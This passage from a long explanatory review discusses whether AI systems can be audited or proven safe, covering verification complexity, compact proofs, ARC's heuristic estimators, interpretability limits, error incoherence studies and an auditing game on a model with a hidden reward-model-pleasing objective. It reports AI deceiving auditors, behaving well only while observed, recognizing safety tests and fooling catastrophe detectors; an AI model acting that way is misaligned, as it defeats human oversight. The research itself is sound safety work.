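An auditor might settle for estimating how often the robot enters the stairwell. If it stayed out on about 3,000 random floors, the auditor could be 95% confident that it enters on fewer than one floor in a thousand, but still could not tell a robot that never enters from one that enters on one floor in a billion. For a single linear model, Barceló and colleagues describe an efficient way to estimate the share of inputs that lead to failure, even when it is very small, to within a chosen percentage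 of its true value. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can do this for neural networks in general.

An auditor could also consider only realistic inputs. If two rules fire together only on floors that no warehouse would have, their combined effect may not matter. But somebody has to decide which floors are realistic. *Hard to Explain* (2024) examines the case where a neural network makes that judgment about the inputs to a simpler model. How hard the network is to analyze then determines how hard the whole task is, so the auditor loses the advantage of having a simple model to explain.

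Interpretability in these results also means being able to compute an explanation efficiently, which is different from a person being able to take it in. A computer can quickly check a linear model with a million inputs, though nobody could keep its weights in mind. Barceló and colleagues do not claim their definition is the right one. It suits an auditor who wants to verify a property better than one who wants a general idea of how a network works.

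### From votes to layers

In H, every rule votes directly on the move. In a layered network, some rules take the outputs of others as input, and in Othello-GPT later layers correct or cancel what earlier ones did. The theorems about voting don't describe how such a network combines its rules. But a layered network can include a vote as one of its steps, so layered networks as a class are at least as hard to check as voting ensembles.

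Greater depth may make networks even harder to analyze. Barceló and colleagues compared networks of different depths on the minimum-change question, limiting how many digits each weight could have. They proved that 6-layer networks are easier to analyze as a class than 36-layer networks, if a standard but unproven assumption about complexity classes is true. We can infer little from this about any two particular networks, since a 36-layer network might do something very simple.

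Bassan, Amir and colleagues found one kind of base model, neural networks, for which voting adds no difficulty of this sort. Placing the networks side by side and adding a final layer that counts their votes turns the ensemble into a single network, so a question about the ensemble becomes a question about one slightly larger network. This doesn't help an auditor much, because the questions in the table are already hard for one network.

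Robot S is also a neural network, and keeping its goal in one place does not make it an exception. Suppose S has its usual destination entry and search but uses two linear models to decide whether the stairwell is closed. Each square of the floor has a number, and the models add up the numbers of the squares that hold shelves. S treats the stairwell as closed unless the total equals a particular target. An auditor can read "loading bay" in the entry, change it to "canteen" and watch the robot go there. But to find out whether any arrangement of shelves makes S treat the stairwell as open, the auditor has to solve a subset-sum problem.

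Either robot is easy to verify if its engineers build it the right way. If S never extends a route onto a stairwell, no route can contain one, wherever the destination is. If H's veto subtracts 121 votes and none of its 40 rules adds more than three, no combination of rules can outvote it. In both cases, the auditor doesn't have to check the trillion combinations. But training might not produce such a large veto. A five-vote veto is enough on every floor where at most two of the three rules fire, so a robot trained only on such floors could score perfectly and still drive into the stairwell the first time it encounters a floor where all three fire.

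## Can either kind of network be proven to behave well?

An auditor normally has to assess a network as it is after training. Whether such a network "cannot be verified as safe" depends on what has to be proven and how long the proof would be.

### What a proof needs

A proof needs a property stated in mathematics, a set of inputs, and an argument short enough for somebody to check. The claim "H never moves onto a stairwell, on any ten-by-ten floor" supplies the first two, while "H is safe" and "S is safe" supply neither. Reading "loading bay" in S's destination entry doesn't give an auditor a formal statement of which ways of getting there are acceptable.

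There is no agreed formal definition of "safe" for either kind of network. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well. ARC's *Competing with sampling* instead uses a "catastrophe detector", a second AI system that labels each output as catastrophic or not. Because the detector is a program, "the detector never labels an output catastrophic" is a precise property. But a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it.

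People can prove narrower properties, such as how often a network gives the right answer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements of the form

average score of the network over all inputs ≥ b.

Each proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and computes b, and an argument, written once, that b never exceeds the true average, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. The time people spend finding the proof doesn't count, because whoever checks it doesn't have to repeat that work.

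### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer and one attention head. On average, the networks get 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists right.

The researchers worked out how one network does this and then confirmed the account on all 151. The attention head gives larger numbers in the list more weight, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of one. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the network usually outputs the largest. A direct path from the last number to the output bypasses the head and contributes little.

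They wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees. These are four of them, with accuracies averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |

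The brute-force proof runs the network on every list and requires no understanding of it.

The cubic proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. Take the list 12, 50, 31, 7. The program checks simpler lists made from the same numbers, such as 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7, which keep 50 as the largest and 7 in last place but contain at most one other number. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right, because a mixture of 12 and 31 can't distort the output more than the worse of the two. The program therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, and their count grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Some accuracy is lost because, when the network fails on one simple list, the program must count every list that depends on it as a failure. The program also assumes the worst order of the numbers instead of trying every order.

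The sub-cubic proofs don't check every combination of three numbers. Since attention rises steadily with size and hardly depends on the last number, the program can group the numbers well below the largest and treat each as the worst in its group. This takes much less computation, but the guarantee drops to 70.2%.

The savings grow with the size of the problem. According to the paper's cost formulas, going from lists of four to lists of 20 would multiply the work of the brute-force proof by about 4 × 10²⁹ and the work of the cubic proof by 25.

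Even the 95.3% guarantee would not satisfy an auditor worried about rare failures. It allows for errors on about 787,000 lists, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong. Filan (2025) raised this problem with Gross in the AXRP podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Gross answered that the same method can address claims such as "no input causes this failure", but that the bounds might be much worse.

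### Assuming the worst about everything else

In an ordinary ablation, researchers choose what replaces the parts they remove. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", in which the unexplained parts instead take whatever values would hurt performance most. Understanding the network shortens the proof because each fact about a part either removes cases to check or makes the worst case less bad.

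The refinement in the table is an example. Suppose one part of the network adds 0 to the score of the right answer when the largest number is 20 and 10 when it is 21, while another part adds 10 when it is 20 and 0 when it is 21, so the total is always 10. A program that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0, which could happen only if the largest number were 20 and 21 at once. (An auditor of H makes the same mistake by adding up the votes of rules that can't fire together.) If the researchers know that the second part depends mainly on the largest number, they can add its average for each largest number to the first part before looking for the worst case, which here gives the correct 10. In the real proofs, this step raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

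Some of what remains has no known pattern, and Gross and colleagues call the resulting errors "structureless". The network computes its attention weights by multiplying several tables of numbers. Replacing the product with its one dominant pattern causes only a small error. To shorten the proof further, however, the researchers simplified each table separately, which meant assuming that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. This made the limit on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial.

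A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. Depth makes this worse. A standard way to limit the error after layer l is

eₗ ≤ Kₗ · eₗ₋₁ + δₗ,

where δₗ is the new error in that layer and Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and can triple what it receives, the limit after ten layers is about 295. If no layer magnifies anything, it is 0.1. *BlockCert* (2025), a method for certifying simplified copies of a transformer's layers, combines its errors in this way.

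In the interview with Filan, Gross distinguished two kinds of noise. Some does nothing anywhere in the network, and further training might suppress it. The rest comes from parts that are useful elsewhere in the network, so nobody can simply remove it. For instance, random directions in a large space barely overlap, but proving this for 10,000 of them means comparing about 50 million pairs. A much faster method would solve open problems in computer science. He still hadn't encountered anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs.

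### One algorithm or many rules

A short proof relies on facts that each cover many cases. For example, the fact that attention rises with size covers all 64 numbers at once. If the network had learned 64 unrelated rules, the program would have to check each one, and it might also have to check combinations of rules that affected one another. This suggests that a compact algorithm allows a short proof, while a proof about a bag of heuristics would tend to need a separate case for every rule and combination.

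This is an inference, because no study seems to have compared the shortest proofs for two networks that behave the same, one built on a single algorithm and the other on many rules. The largest-number networks offer a hint, because the researchers could shorten the proof for attention, where they had a simple account, but not for copying, where they had none.

A network can also have a compact algorithm without having a localized goal. The largest-number networks, for example, pursue no goal at all. Robot S would be easier to prove things about if its search worked the same way at every square, and storing the destination in one entry makes little difference to that. H might be easy too if its 40 rules were copies of one rule facing in different directions.

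*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) supports this last point. It studies networks that learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Earlier researchers had treated one layer as a black box or described it by trying every input. The paper finds that the layer's neurons together approximate an area by adding up many thin slices, a method called numerical integration, and backs this account with a formal proof. One description therefore covers all the neurons, as the rules of Othello do for the patterns in Othello-GPT. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned competing explanations of some related networks into proofs, and the more complete explanation gave shorter proofs with tighter bounds.

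The closest thing to a test of the inference is *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026). A crosscoder is a tool that redescribes the activations of many layers as a combination of a few active features. The paper outlines how to turn such a description into a proof automatically, by working out the effect of each feature alone and adding up the results. The error this causes is

interaction error = | f(u) − Σᵥ gᵥ(uᵥ) |,

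where u lists how strongly each feature is active, f(u) is what a layer does with all of them together, and gᵥ(uᵥ) is the estimated effect of feature v alone. If features never interacted, this error could be zero and the proof would need only one calculation per feature. In general, the number of possible interactions grows exponentially.

In a small language model that writes stories, the strongest feature at each neuron supplied on average only 30% of the total input from features. The errors were too large to guarantee anything meaningful about the whole model, though not about single layers. Training crosscoders with a penalty on interactions raised the strongest feature's share to 60%, and the crosscoders reproduced the activations almost as accurately. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance in one layer,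 compared with 10% without the penalty.

These results support the idea that interactions make proofs require a lot of computation. But the model stayed the same and only its description changed, so some of the interactions an auditor has to deal with come from how researchers divide the network into parts. Features are also not the same as heuristics, so the study doesn't directly compare rules with search.

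Proofs about larger models give little reason to expect a behavior to be confined to a small part of the network. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used solvers, programs that check logical claims exhaustively, on circuits from a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two tasks were to close a quotation with the right kind of mark and to close a bracket with the right kind of bracket. A circuit Somani constructed for quotation marks passed the check with three connections. For brackets, the extracted circuit matched the model exactly only when it included all 144 attention heads. The tasks are almost identical, so an auditor could hardly have predicted this difference. Somani concludes that, at this scale, people have to build the object they can verify.

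Other methods make the task easier by covering fewer inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies a mechanism only for inputs close to a particular example. Its success rate was 90% when it considered only the top 20 candidates but 40% with the full vocabulary, mainly because the full vocabulary required very pessimistic assumptions about the remaining candidates. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that work on formal guarantees for circuits and for whole models still deals with small networks.

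### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC responds to these difficulties by giving up on certainty. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess. "Heuristic" here describes the reasoning about the network, not the rules inside it. Unlike a proof checker, which can only accept or reject, a heuristic estimator can revise its guess as new arguments come in.

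Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any calculation, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, so the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the guess to 90.5. Proofs for all 20 digits give the exact answer, 78.

The estimator treats quantities as independent until an argument connects them. In H, three rules together outvote the veto on the stairwell. Suppose 30% of floors have a shelf to the north, 30% have a shelf to the south, and the robot is in the western half on 50%. The estimated chance that all three rules fire is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 4.5%. If somebody points out that shelves in this warehouse always stand on both sides of an aisle, the estimate rises to 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. This method avoids checking a trillion combinations, but the first estimate was too low by a factor of more than three because it didn't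 account for how the shelves are arranged.

This is a serious problem if a network's parts work together in ways that nobody has noticed. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that breaking a model into simple pieces isn't enough, and that the pieces must also be unable to "conspire", because deception would lie in how they interact. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports a preliminary result that supports this, finding significant interactions in sleeper agents, models that researchers have trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears.

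Estimating a probability can take far less computation than random testing when the structure is known. *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see it, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. The explanation that an estimator relies on could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only an algorithm has to read it. ARC therefore doesn't need people to be able to read either a goal or a rule.

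ARC also wants these estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means never assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 that are tested. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average output at 1. If ARC's estimator started from an estimate of zero and had no explanation for the results, it should estimate 100/2ⁿ, because the tests covered only those 100 inputs. Good behavior in tests would therefore do very little to raise the estimate of how well a model behaves unless an explanation accounted for it.

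ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation, such an estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the computation. But these networks had not learned anything, so they contained neither goals nor rules, and the method relies on their weights being random.

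Trained networks are much harder to prove things about, even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a network with 10 weights that picks the smaller of two numbers. The researchers divided its inputs into regions where its output follows a simple formula, checked each region, and correctly estimated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. This approach becomes impractical in deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The researchers more or less understand a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do, but most of the others are densely connected, and nobody has dealt with the errors in the approximations. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match random sampling on this network.

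Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient way of reading it reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, it would make no difference to an auditor whether its goal had once been in one place. ARC plans to record the structure as training creates it, before anything can hide it, but its researchers don't yet know how.

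### When several explanations fit

Even a correct explanation may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

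The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logical steps that were consistent with the neurons' activity, and found an average of about 536 per circuit. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when edited. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

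Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. XOR is extremely simple, so it may allow unusually many explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models could be different, but argue that somebody would have to show why. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

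An auditor who finds a candidate for a network's goal therefore shouldn't assume it is the only one, because passing the tests doesn't rule out other accounts that also pass. One auditor of S might find an entry that redirects the robot when edited, while another finds a different group of activations that passes the same test. Or they might agree on the place, but one reads it as "loading bay" and the other as "blue paint". Mini and colleagues' maze agent had other cheese-seeking mechanisms that nobody located, so the problem isn't limited to toy networks.

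How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to do. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not have to be unique if it predicts behavior or lets people control it. If overwriting either entry reliably sends S to the canteen, the auditor can use either one. But an auditor who wants to know where S would go on a floor unlike those tested may get different answers from the two readings. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out as well as those it includes.

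A valid proof doesn't have this problem, because its conclusion is about behavior. In the proofs by Gross and colleagues, the program's bound holds for any weights, even if the explanation behind the program is wrong. A bad explanation weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it false. Two auditors with incompatible explanations can each prove a bound for the same network and keep the higher one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly finds circuits in image-recognition networks that provably agree with the full network throughout a region of inputs, and this guarantee would hold even if other circuits also agreed with the network there.

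But a proof that S always reaches the bay would not show which reading of S's entry is right if the proof covered only floors where the bay has the only blue paint.

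## Which kind is easier to predict in situations nobody tested?

A person can understand a mechanism completely and still be unable to predict what it will do. The 3n+1 rule, for example, halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until the result is 1. Starting from 26, the sequence runs 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which takes 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. A child can apply the rule, but a person can't tell from reading it that two neighboring numbers will behave so differently.

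In a 2022 post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov argues that a program that is easy to read may be hard to predict. Programmers prefer short programs because their time costs more than the computer's, and the shortest program for a problem is usually some kind of search with a simple objective. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. For ten items, that takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

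Vendrov thinks training doesn't share programmers' preference for explicit search, because it has to work within a fixed amount of computation. The result may be a collection of heuristics that no programmer would write and few people could read, but Vendrov suggests that it may also be "simpler and more predictable in the sense that really matters". He speculates that an AI agent trained from start to finish could be safer than a system that writes ordinary code on request, because the code would inherit programmers' preference for explicit search.

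The 3n+1 rule supports only half of this. It shows that a short description doesn't guarantee predictable behavior, but it doesn't show whether long collections of rules are any better. Vendrov's other example, Rule 110, is evidence against the other half. It updates a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell turns off if it and its two neighbors are all on, all off, or off except for the left neighbor, and otherwise it turns on. These are eight tiny rules about three cells each, which looks more like robot H than robot S. Yet Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. Both examples are hard to predict because each step works on the result of the last one, and both robots also work this way.

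Vendrov also has an intuition that, of two equally capable systems, the one that searches is more likely to fail catastrophically in a new setting. A plausible reason is that the more options a search compares, the more likely it is to pick one that looks good because of a mistake. Suppose S's map wrongly shows a glass wall as an open passage. S heads for the false passage whenever it seems to save a step, even if only one route in a thousand goes that way. H runs into the glass only if its votes happen to take it there.

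But an auditor may not be able to tell from a network's structure whether it has this weakness. The network inside AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, learned by imitating the results of a search. Vendrov expects that the network itself doesn't search but thinks it might fail in similar ways.

### Knowing the result but not the route

A commenter on Neel Nanda's essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) points out that someone who plays a fair game against Stockfish can't predict its moves but can be almost certain of losing. An auditor who knows a system's goal, and knows that the system is good at achieving it, can predict the outcome without knowing the steps. The 3n+1 rule is also predictable in this sense. Computers have checked every starting number up to more than 10²⁰, and all of them reach 1, however many steps it takes.

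Without seeing the layout, an auditor can also predict that S will reach the loading bay if there is a way through. To predict whether H will get there, the auditor needs the exact layout and has to count the votes square by square.

H is easier to predict, however, if the auditor wants to know the robot's next move. Suppose S has two routes to the bay, one of 14 steps that starts north and one of 16 that starts east. If somebody blocks the shorter route with a shelf right next to the bay, S starts east instead, even though the shelf is a dozen squares away. H's first move stays the same, because its rules respond mainly to the squares next to the robot.

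Predicting the result also depends on the system being as capable in the new setting as in the old one. Several commenters on Nanda's essay thought a good human player could beat Stockfish if it started without its queen. A version of Leela Chess Zero trained for this handicap does much better, and one commenter who had played it many times rarely won. So an engine's strength in normal games isn't enough to predict how well it will play in unusual ones, even though its goal is the same.

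The goal itself may cause more trouble. The auditor may have misread S's entry as "loading bay" when it means "blue paint". Even if the auditor reads the entry correctly, it doesn't determine which bay S will choose in a warehouse with two loading bays. S may also have another goal, like the maze agent that sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese.

### What an incomplete audit costs

No audit of a large network will be complete, so it matters what happens when the auditor misses something.

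Suppose the auditor of S has made the mistake about blue paint, and the owner then repaints the floor so that the only blue is by the street door. S now takes every parcel there. It finds the shortest route from anywhere on the floor and goes around any pallet the staff put in its path. The auditor made one mistake, and S now uses all its skill at finding routes to reach the wrong destination.

Suppose the auditor of H has found 39 of its 40 rules. Missing one rule usually won't matter much. A rule worth one vote changes the robot's move only when the leading directions are within a vote of each other, and later moves may make up for the difference.

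But the missing rule could be one of the three that together outvote the veto on the stairwell. The auditor then sees that the other two can't outvote the veto and reports that H never enters the stairwell. Suppose H passes a stairwell on one floor in 100, and all three rules fire in 4.5% of those cases. H then falls down the stairs on about one floor in 2,200. A test on 1,000 random floors would have a 64% chance of including no falls, since (1 − 0.00045)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.64.

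If a misdelivered parcel costs $10 and a fall costs $20,000, S loses $10 per delivery after the repainting and H loses an average of $9. The average losses are similar, but the staff will notice S's mistake on the first day, whereas H may work for months before it falls.

This comparison makes S look better than a more capable system might, because S has no information about whether it is being observed. A system that understood its situation and had the wrong goal might deliver parcels correctly for as long as people were checking. Failing to find that goal would then be both the larger error and the harder one to notice.

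### Whether real failures are systematic or scattered

If the main danger is a goal that the auditor has missed, failures should tend to serve that goal. AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested instead that very capable AI might behave inconsistently, pointing out that humans are the smartest creatures around and are still "a hot mess."

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure this, with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

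error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's typical answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from the typical one. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose errors are all departures from its typical answer.

The researchers tested models that were at the frontier in summer 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, software bugs and questions about safety. In every setting, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers split the answers to each science question into a shorter and a longer half by length of reasoning, accuracy was about the same, but the longer half was more incoherent. Long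 reasoning may make more of the wrong answers look plausible, in which case this result partly reflects the questions. Larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but somewhat more incoherent on the hardest.

The experiment closest to robot S used small networks trained to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

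*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case (and the blog post is worse)*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the measure is only a share of a model's error. A nearly perfect model scores as highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, and a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. It also argues that the paper's conclusions about superintelligent systems don't follow from its experiments, and that the paper assumes that models won't deceive people on purpose.

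Sohl-Dickstein replied that he had corrected the blog post but stood by the paper. He would find it reassuring if errors were mostly variance, because a wrong goal would then differ between copies of the model and would not last. He argued that deception would count as bias, since a deceptive model consistently brings about an outcome people don't want. That is true if the measurement includes the bad outcome, but a model that answers correctly whenever it might be under test would show neither bias nor variance in the measurement, so this method would not detect it.

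A more technical criticism came in October 2026. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out what the measure does on multiple-choice questions where each attempt gives a single letter. For one question, it is approximately

error-incoherence ≈ (1 − pₘ) / (1 − p_g),

where pₘ is the share of attempts that give the model's most common answer and p_g is the share that give the correct one. If a model is right eight times out of nine, its most common answer is the correct one, so the two shares are equal and the score is 1. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right one once, the score is (1/9) / (8/9) = 0.125. As models improve, more of their most common answers are correct, so the score can rise even if their answers vary less.

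Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the original data for three families of models using four other measures of incoherence, such as how often two attempts at a question disagree. On the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge test, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. The claim that larger models are less coherent on hard questions therefore looks weak. The link between longer reasoning and incoherence, which Hägele and colleagues call their most robust finding, has better support.

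Graham and colleagues also asked 29 models 175 questions with clear or high-stakes answers, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic took an average of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means no contradictions. Models that researchers had trained further on a narrow set of bad examples contradicted themselves much more. One that had learned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions, and it gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Researchers often use such models as stand-ins for AI with a stable bad goal, but these results suggest that many of them have no such stable goal for an auditor to find.

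Repeating the same question can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine frontier models three dilemmas, each with two defensible choices. In one, an agent at a chemical plant detects a leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. They wrote five versions of each dilemma that differed only in wording, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of seriousness. Rewording alone changed a model's rate of acting by up to 99 percentage points.

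A difference of 99 points means the model almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another, so its choices weren't random. It was responding to something that should not have mattered, much as H responds to blue paint. An auditor could predict the model's choice very well by knowing what that was, but not by knowing only its stated goals.

Other failures seem to depend more on the situation than on the model. *The Shadow Self* (2026) tested 21 AI agents for risky behavior and found that the worst 10% of scenarios accounted for about 37% of all risky actions, and the worst 20% for 63%. An auditor who can identify those scenarios can predict a large share of the failures without looking inside the agents, though either a shared goal or a shared heuristic could explain the pattern.

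On long tasks, by contrast, the same agent in the same situation can do well many times and then fail badly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such tasks, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovers. The meltdowns don't seem to happen because the model runs out of room for its records. An auditor could use past runs to estimate how often meltdowns happen, but not to predict which run will have the next one.

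All these studies measure behavior, so they can't show whether a model resembles S or H inside. A search cut short at random would produce scattered failures, while a fixed set of rules like H's fails the same way every time on the same floor.

### One layer of defense among several

If a model's behavior can mislead, an obvious answer is to look inside the model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that people can currently discover the tricks that get around a model's safeguards only by trial and error, and that looking inside models might make it possible to block all of them systematically.

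Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of neural networks, used to hold a similar view. He now thinks that, without a major breakthrough, studying neither internals nor behavior will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems, where "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. The tools for studying internals miss things, and nobody has known correct answers to check their results against. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

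His argument about proving a negative is most relevant to the choice between S and H. An auditor who finds no signs of deception may have overlooked them, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a network is enough or it takes 99.99%. Nanda thinks that networks contain some clean structure and a long tail of odd heuristics and special cases. He guesses that important abilities such as deception are in the clean part, but he isn't sure. If he is right, an auditor could skip much of the tail and still find the worst problems, but otherwise the audit could miss the equivalent of H's stairwell rules.

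When a reader mentioned probes that had detected deception with 95% to 99% accuracy, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could exceed 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. He still values them as one layer of defense. A probe that takes little compute can run all the time and trigger a slower check, such as having another model read the first one's written reasoning. Two checks that each miss 10% of cases together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still miss 10% if they fail on the same cases. An imperfect check of a model's internals is therefore most useful when it fails for different reasons than behavioral tests do.

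By December 2025, Nanda's team had therefore stopped aiming for a near-complete understanding of a model (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). It now picks tasks that it can measure on current models and that resemble what safety will require later, such as making a model believe it is not being tested. Nanda's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had recognized its safety tests as tests. A very simple edit, based on the difference between the activations for two kinds of prompt, largely solved the problem.

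His team had a similar experience with sparse autoencoders, tools that redescribe a network's activations as a combination of a few features. These tools helped the researchers find explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods worked better when they already knew which concept they were looking for. An auditor who suspects that S is looking for blue paint should therefore try a probe first, though one who has no idea what drives H may learn more from a sparse autoencoder.

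Some people still hope for full reverse engineering. One reader of Nanda's essay argued that many AI researchers working together could eventually understand a model well enough to build a new one from the parts they had explained, though not soon. Nanda doesn't rule out something like this, because he doesn't feel able to predict what thousands of expert AI systems would achieve. ARC also still wants complete explanations, though not necessarily ones that people can read.

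Another reader thought that auditors would need to know only whether deception is rising or falling, without a full list of rules or an exact reading of the goal. On this view, a capable model will either hide its real goals or help people correct them, and each tendency reinforces itself from one generation of models to the next. But measured deception would also fall if models became better at hiding it from the auditors' tools.

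## When language models are audited, does the problem turn up in one place or many?

Nobody has reverse-engineered a large language model as thoroughly as the Sokoban agent or Othello-GPT, so the evidence about where an unwanted tendency is located in such a model is less direct. Much of it comes from auditing games, in which one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

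### A hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model that had learned to please reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, also examined this model and describes the setup. Training had taught the model that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. It gave answers that fit these biases and concealed why.

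*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams identified the objective. That is a good result for detection, but a team could succeed by naming the objective without finding where it was in the network.

The 2026 study came closer to a location. Its researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which turns a network's activations into a ranked list of words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the network's final layer, at that point in the text and later, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. The list then comes from

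word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h)),

where h is the activations at one layer and one position, J is the average effect of that layer on the final one, and W is the table the network itself uses to turn final activations into words. The other two operations only rescale the numbers. A word near the top of the list is one that these activations tend to make the model say sooner or later, though it may never do so.

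At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words, both when a prompt touched on one of the biases and when it only asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens, an older tool that applies W to the activations without first correcting for the layers in between, showed neither word even in the model with the objective.

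These words are signs of the objective, but they don't show that the objective is located there. The researchers already knew which words to look for, and most of the others listed were ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant". They also report only readings for this model, not the editing test that a goal representation has to pass. The model might use an idea like "please the reward model" each time it answers, as robot S uses its destination entry. Or it might have a separate habit for each bias, such as adding chocolate whenever somebody asks for a recipe, and merely retain what it had learned about reward models. Blocking the two words and checking whether the model still adds chocolate would help separate these explanations.

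### Fifty-six planted behaviors

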